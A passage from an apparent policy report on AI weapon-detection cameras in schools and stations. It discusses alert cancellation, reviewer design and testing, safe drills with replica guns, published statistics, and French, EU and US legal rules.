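The rule should cover software alerts only. Anyone who sees a gun in person should call 911 immediately. Dispatchers can separate the two cases by asking whether the caller saw the object or a picture of it. If the caller saw a picture, the dispatcher should contact the reviewers before telling officers that the call is about a person with a gun.

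### Cancelling an alert everywhere

A cancellation that arrives as a separate text message is easy to miss. If the alert is a link to a page, the software can instead cover the picture on that page with the word "cancelled", so anyone who opens the page or already has it open sees the cancellation. Screenshots would still show the original picture, which is another reason to limit who receives the alert.

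The software should also ask each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and somebody should phone those who do not. This becomes a burden if many people receive every alert. The figures for Baltimore County suggest 12 false alerts a day and 15 recipients, so staff would have to acknowledge 180 cancellations a day between them and would probably start tapping the button without reading the message.

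A shorter recipient list reduces both the work and the risk that someone overlooks a cancellation. Suppose each recipient overlooks 1% of cancellations, independently of the others. At least one person would then overlook the cancellation in 14% of cancelled alerts with 15 recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁵), and in 3% with three.

Once police are on their way, the cancellation has to reach them by radio, and the officers should repeat it back. Taylor's work on dispatch errors suggests that a correction won't fully undo the first message. The correction should therefore come as early as possible and state the reason, for example "the object is a bag of chips".

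Reviewers also cancel alerts for real guns by mistake, so cancellations must be reversible. A principal who disagrees should be able to reopen the alert, but only by speaking to a reviewer. The conversation takes perhaps a minute, and it would have given Kenwood's principal the information she says she had missed.

### What should officers hear?

Sending officers the picture is easy, but they may not have time to look at it, so the spoken message has to include the uncertainty. A dispatcher could say, "Camera software flagged an object in a student's hand. A reviewer thinks it may be a gun. No witness has reported one." That takes about ten seconds to say, and officers learn from it that all the reports come from one image.

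An officer might take such a message too lightly. In Taylor's experiment, officers who expected a phone seemed to fire much later when the man drew a gun. So the message shouldn't suggest the object is harmless unless a reviewer has cancelled the alert. Reviewers could choose between "clearly a gun" and "possibly a gun", which would also prevent a doubtful image, like the one of the Florida clarinet, from reaching a school as a confirmed weapon.

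The written record should also mention the software. In SNCF's part of the Olympic trial, one alert led to a fine for a person who had entered a closed tunnel. The official report named the operator who saw the offence on screen but did not mention the algorithm. According to the Comité d'évaluation, this was because a human operator had made the detection. But if police records leave out the software, nobody can later count how many stops began with an alert.

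### When is a second reviewer worth having?

The effect of a second reviewer depends on whether the chain passes an alert when either reviewer passes it or only when both do. The table assumes, as before, that each reviewer passes 95% of real guns and 1% of false alerts. If the same kinds of image fool both reviewers, the lower figure in each range applies for "either" and the higher figure for "both".

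| Police go if | Real guns reaching police per year | False alerts reaching police per year |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer confirms | 0.76 | 220 |
| Both reviewers confirm | 0.72 | 2.2 to 110 |
| Either reviewer confirms | 0.80 | 330 to 438 |

Requiring two reviewers to confirm an alert, instead of one, saves between $550,000 and $1.1 million a year in needless responses. It also loses 0.038 correct alerts a year, worth $380,000 if each prevents $10 million of harm. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile at that value, but not if a correct alert prevents more than about $14 million of harm, or $29 million if the reviewers' errors are independent. Letting either reviewer send police is not worthwhile at $10 million, because the additional needless responses cost more than the additional correct alerts are worth.

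If both reviewers must confirm an alert, the second needs to see only the roughly 220 a year that the first passes. In a related method, RATP staff checked doubtful alerts in pairs and looked at neighbouring cameras for a different angle. The extra angle is probably more valuable than the second person, because it gives the reviewers new evidence.

### What if nobody answers in time?

Every alert needs a time limit and a stated default, so that people know what to do if no one answers it. Suppose reviewers fail to answer 5% of alerts in time. If the default is to send police, officers will respond to 1,100 unreviewed false alerts a year, five times as many as a reviewer would wrongly pass. This default would cost $5.5 million a year and catch 0.04 guns, a benefit worth $400,000.

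A better default is to pass the alert to a backup reviewer. If the backup also misses 5%, only 55 alerts a year go unanswered, and a supervisor could deal with those. But neither reviewer will be able to respond if the network goes down, so several unanswered alerts in a row should trigger a separate warning that the review service is not working. The school should know that it has no gun detection during such an outage.

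An operator can set the time limit for review from its own tests, for example at the time within which reviewers finish 95% of alerts. ZeroEyes' best time of 3 to 5 seconds is a poor basis for the limit. Review of an unattended bag can take longer, and the default response should be a visit by station staff.

At a walk-through scanner, the guard reviews the alert and by default should call police only after finding a weapon. There should be a separate rule for people who refuse a search or run away, since neither act shows that the alert was right.

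### Walking replicas past the cameras

Testers measure detection by having actors carry replica guns past the cameras and counting how many trigger an alert. If the true miss rate is 10% and the trials are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29 (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%). So 29 trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 trials without a miss.

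A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A detector that misses only 5% of guns has a 23% chance of detecting the gun in all 29 trials. Testers can allow some misses if they run more trials, but they have to choose the number beforehand.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

Repeating a failed test until the detector passes makes the pass weaker evidence that the detector works. If a detector misses 10% of guns, it has about a one in five chance of passing at least one of five attempts at a 29-trial test that allows no misses. The operator should therefore publish the results of every attempt, including those made before the vendor changed the settings.

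Walking down the same bright corridor 29 times with the same rifle reveals little more than doing it once. The replicas, clothing, lighting and route need to vary, and some trials should use a pistol held against the leg. If an operator wants a separate result for pistols at night, it needs 29 trials with pistols at night.

The tester should choose routes at random from all the ways into the building, including those without cameras, so that the result reflects gaps in camera coverage as well as software errors. A vendor may fairly object to counting a miss in a corridor where it has no camera, so the report can give one miss rate for all routes and another for routes with cameras.

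### Counting false alarms on ordinary days

Operators can measure the false alarm rate just by running the cameras for long enough. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r per camera-day, the chance of none in n camera-days is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, the rule used in the earlier sections. If thirty cameras run for ten days without a false alarm, the rate is below one per 100 camera-days, with 95% confidence.

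A large network will have some false alarms, and the tester can use their number to calculate an upper limit on the average. If 7,000 cameras raise 12 false alarms in one day, the average could plausibly be as high as about 19 a day, or one per camera every 360 days. One day of testing gives a precise result only for similar days, so the tester still has to spread test days over the year. Because one object can trigger many alerts, the report should also give the number of cameras involved.

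These counts have to include alerts that reviewers cancelled, because counting only the messages sent to the school would measure the detector and the reviewers together.

### Test alerts in the reviewers' queue

Airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it and then reveals that it was a test. A gun detection service can test its reviewers the same way by adding staged alerts to their queue.

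In the 7,000-camera example, reviewers see about 60 false alerts a day. Adding one test alert a day that shows a gun would raise the share of alerts showing a gun from one in 27,600 to one in 61. As in the search experiments, this should help reviewers catch more real guns but may also lead them to confirm more false alerts.

If the team wrongly cancelled none of the first 59 test alerts, that would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. Testing ten reviewers individually to the same standard would take 590 test alerts, 59 for each.

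Measuring how often reviewers wrongly confirm false alerts doesn't require staged images, because the ordinary queue contains plenty of false alerts. If reviewers correctly cancel 299 of them in a row, their rate of wrong confirmations is below 1% with 95% confidence. At 60 false alerts a day, this test takes five days. Someone other than the reviewers has to decide what each image really showed, preferably from the full recording.

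Reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests. They would notice pictures from a film set and memorise a small collection, so the images should come from staged walks past the operator's own cameras and show the right date and time. Even then, reviewers may assume that every clearly visible gun is a test and confirm it without the urgency that a real one needs. Measuring how quickly they respond to tests would not reveal this, so they need to know that confirming an alert always starts the same procedure.

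The greatest danger in testing is that a test alert reaches the police. The software has to stop a confirmed test alert before it notifies anyone else, and the operator should check that this works while the link to the police is disconnected. An unexpected picture of a gunman in the school's corridor could cause the police to respond to a false alarm, which human review is meant to prevent.

### Drills for the whole chain

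Testing the detector and the reviewers separately would not have revealed the failure at Kenwood, where the reviewers judged the alert correctly. A full drill starts with a false alert and follows it to every recipient. Observers record how long the reviewers take to cancel it, when each person acknowledges the cancellation, and whether anyone still believes there is a gun.

The drill should include the mistake the designers hope to prevent. For example, an assistant principal could phone the school resource officer about an alert that reviewers have already cancelled. The officer and the dispatcher should find the cancellation and stop the call. Another drill could begin with a staged gun and test whether the location and the words "possibly a gun" reach the officers unchanged.

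Four drills with 15 recipients each test 60 deliveries of the cancellation. A weak phone signal or an expired login can affect all 15 people at once, so the drills may provide little more evidence than four trials. Even if everyone acknowledges the cancellation, that may not be enough to show a failure rate below 5%. The operator needs to hold the drills at different hours, especially in the evening, when the alert at Kenwood occurred. It should also repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

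Staff who know a drill is coming will watch their phones, so an unannounced drill gives a more realistic response time. It is safe only if it is limited to sending messages and a controller is ready to reveal the test before anyone calls the police or locks a door.

### Keeping staged tests safe

A realistic replica gun can alarm anyone who sees it, and an armed officer or bystander may shoot the person carrying it. Staged walks should therefore take place in a closed building, with barriers at the entrances and a controller who can stop the test by radio. The police commander, the 911 center and officers on patrol need to know the time and place. The controller should inspect every replica and keep real guns and ammunition out of the test area.

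Testing with replica guns in a closed building leaves out the crowds that can hide a gun from cameras. Informed adult volunteers can stand in for the crowd, but schools should not use pupils. Marking the replicas in orange would be safer but could change the result, because the software may have learned to detect dark metal.

No test should send armed officers to a person carrying a replica weapon without telling them it is a test. A simulator can show how a dispatcher's message affects officers' reactions without the risk of a shooting. Officers who take part in a physical drill should leave their weapons outside and be searched before it starts.

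During any test, a separate team has to watch for real alerts, or someone could dismiss a real gun as part of the exercise. Tests with abandoned bags are less dangerous, but the tester should know what is in each bag, and station staff should know which bags are tests, so that nobody calls out bomb disposal.

### What should an operator publish?

Seminole County's schools pay $250,000 for ZeroEyes, according to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Officials declined to disclose whether it had ever stopped a real threat, and gave no figures on confirmed threats. A parent who asked for statistics after the clarinet alert could have learned a good deal from these:

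| Figure | Unit |
|---|---|
| False alarms before review | Per 1,000 camera-days, or per 1,000 people scanned |
| Real weapons, replicas and other harmless detections | Number of each per year |
| Staged guns missed | Number missed out of number of walks |
| Test guns that reviewers cancelled | Number cancelled out of number shown |
| False alerts that reviewers confirmed | Number confirmed out of number reviewed |
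| Time from alert to decision | Seconds, median and slowest 5% |
| Cancellations acknowledged within a minute | Number acknowledged out of number sent |
| Police responses to false alerts | Number per year, with the number in which officers drew guns |

Most of these figures are already in the software's logs or would come from the tests above. A district-wide count of false alarms would be of little use to attackers, though vendors may argue that publishing it would help them, as Evolv did about its scanner's weaknesses. A district with very few incidents can combine several years of figures so that nobody can identify a pupil from them.

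### What French law requires

Article 10 of the 2023 Olympics law (Journal officiel de la République française, 2023) permits the software only to draw attention to events on a fixed list. An alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, and the software must remain under human control at all times.

The law also requires a test in conditions similar to real use, with a validation report. The authorities must publish a certificate of conformity before anyone uses the software. The system must log its alerts automatically, and the operator must keep a register of what followed each alert and who had access to it.

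The register is the most useful of these requirements for detecting a failure like Kenwood's. The human control clause would have helped less, because a person did decide to contact the police. The law doesn't specify how many people may receive an alert, how a cancellation reaches them or how long a review may take.

It also sets no pass mark for the test. The Comité d'évaluation found that the operators had broadly followed the required procedures, yet most of the railways' abandoned-bag alerts were false. Reviewers' training was short. RATP gave its staff about an hour on the software, and the Paris police gave theirs two hours. SNCF provided six hours of training, including a two-hour ethics session that the decree did not require.

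In 2026 parliament allowed the software to run in more places but barely changed these safeguards. The bill that the Sénat published in July leaves the human control clause unchanged, replaces the list of services that could act on alerts with "competent security services", and moves the deadline for the evaluation report from 2027 to 2030, the year the trial ends. The government argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026) that more varied and frequent use would teach the evaluators more. That is true only if they also measure missed bags and weapons. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will continue.

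The new sites may include the Gare du Nord and Marseille Saint-Charles stations, as well as airports, all of which the transport minister named, according to Başhoruz (2026) in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*. Outside the trial, French cities have little legal scope to analyse camera images by algorithm. In January, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against Nice because no law allowed such analysis to be done systematically, Clubic reports.

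### Does the EU AI Act cover these detectors?

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would address several of the weaknesses at Kenwood, especially the doubts about training.

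The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably do not apply to a plain gun or bag detector. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its entries on policing cover such things as lie detectors, profiling and assessing whether someone may commit a crime, and those on education cover admissions, grading and cheating in tests. Finding a gun-shaped object or a stationary suitcase matches none of these. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, are meant to settle such questions, but they were still a draft open to consultation.

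Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, and that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status. The draft also assesses connected systems as a whole, so a bag detector could become high-risk if the vendor combined it with software that identified the owner by biometric data. It is debatable here, as in the French complaint about SNCF, whether following a red coat from camera to camera counts as identification.

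If it does count, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, in addition to general oversight. The law may exempt police from this two-person check where it considers the check disproportionate. This is the clearest legal model for a second reviewer, but it applies to identifying people rather than detecting weapons.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which the vendor can often carry out itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that most of the technical standards for this were still being written. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum detection rate for guns.

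An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though it is unclear how this affects public authorities. A station operator that wants these protections sooner can write them into its contract.

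### State contracts and the SAFETY Act

American state laws have mostly affected which detectors schools can buy with public money. Jacobs reports that lawmakers in several states where ZeroEyes has lobbyists passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved vendor. Kansas lawmakers, for example, drafted a grant programme in 2024 for software that was patented, already in use in at least 30 states and able to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm.

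These criteria measure how popular a product is and how many kinds of gun it can recognise. Software that recognises 300 kinds of gun could still mistake a clarinet for one. A state can reasonably want to keep untested products out of schools. Its purchasing law could instead require the staged walks and false alarm counts described above, and any vendor whose product passed would qualify.

The Kansas draft also required a designation under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that encourages companies to develop anti-terrorism technology. ZeroEyes and Evolv both advertise this designation. Before granting it, the Department of Homeland Security examines the vendor's evidence that the product is useful and effective, along with the legal risks of selling it. The designation limits how much the vendor can owe in lawsuits over an act of terrorism.

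The designation is evidence that officials have looked at the product. But the department does not publish the error rates it saw, and a school can't assume that anyone tested the software on cameras like its own or followed an alert through to its local police. Certification, a higher level, requires the department to find that the product performs as intended and is safe to use. Both levels protect the vendor only in cases that the government treats as terrorism, so neither would normally limit a lawsuit over a false alarm like Kenwood's.
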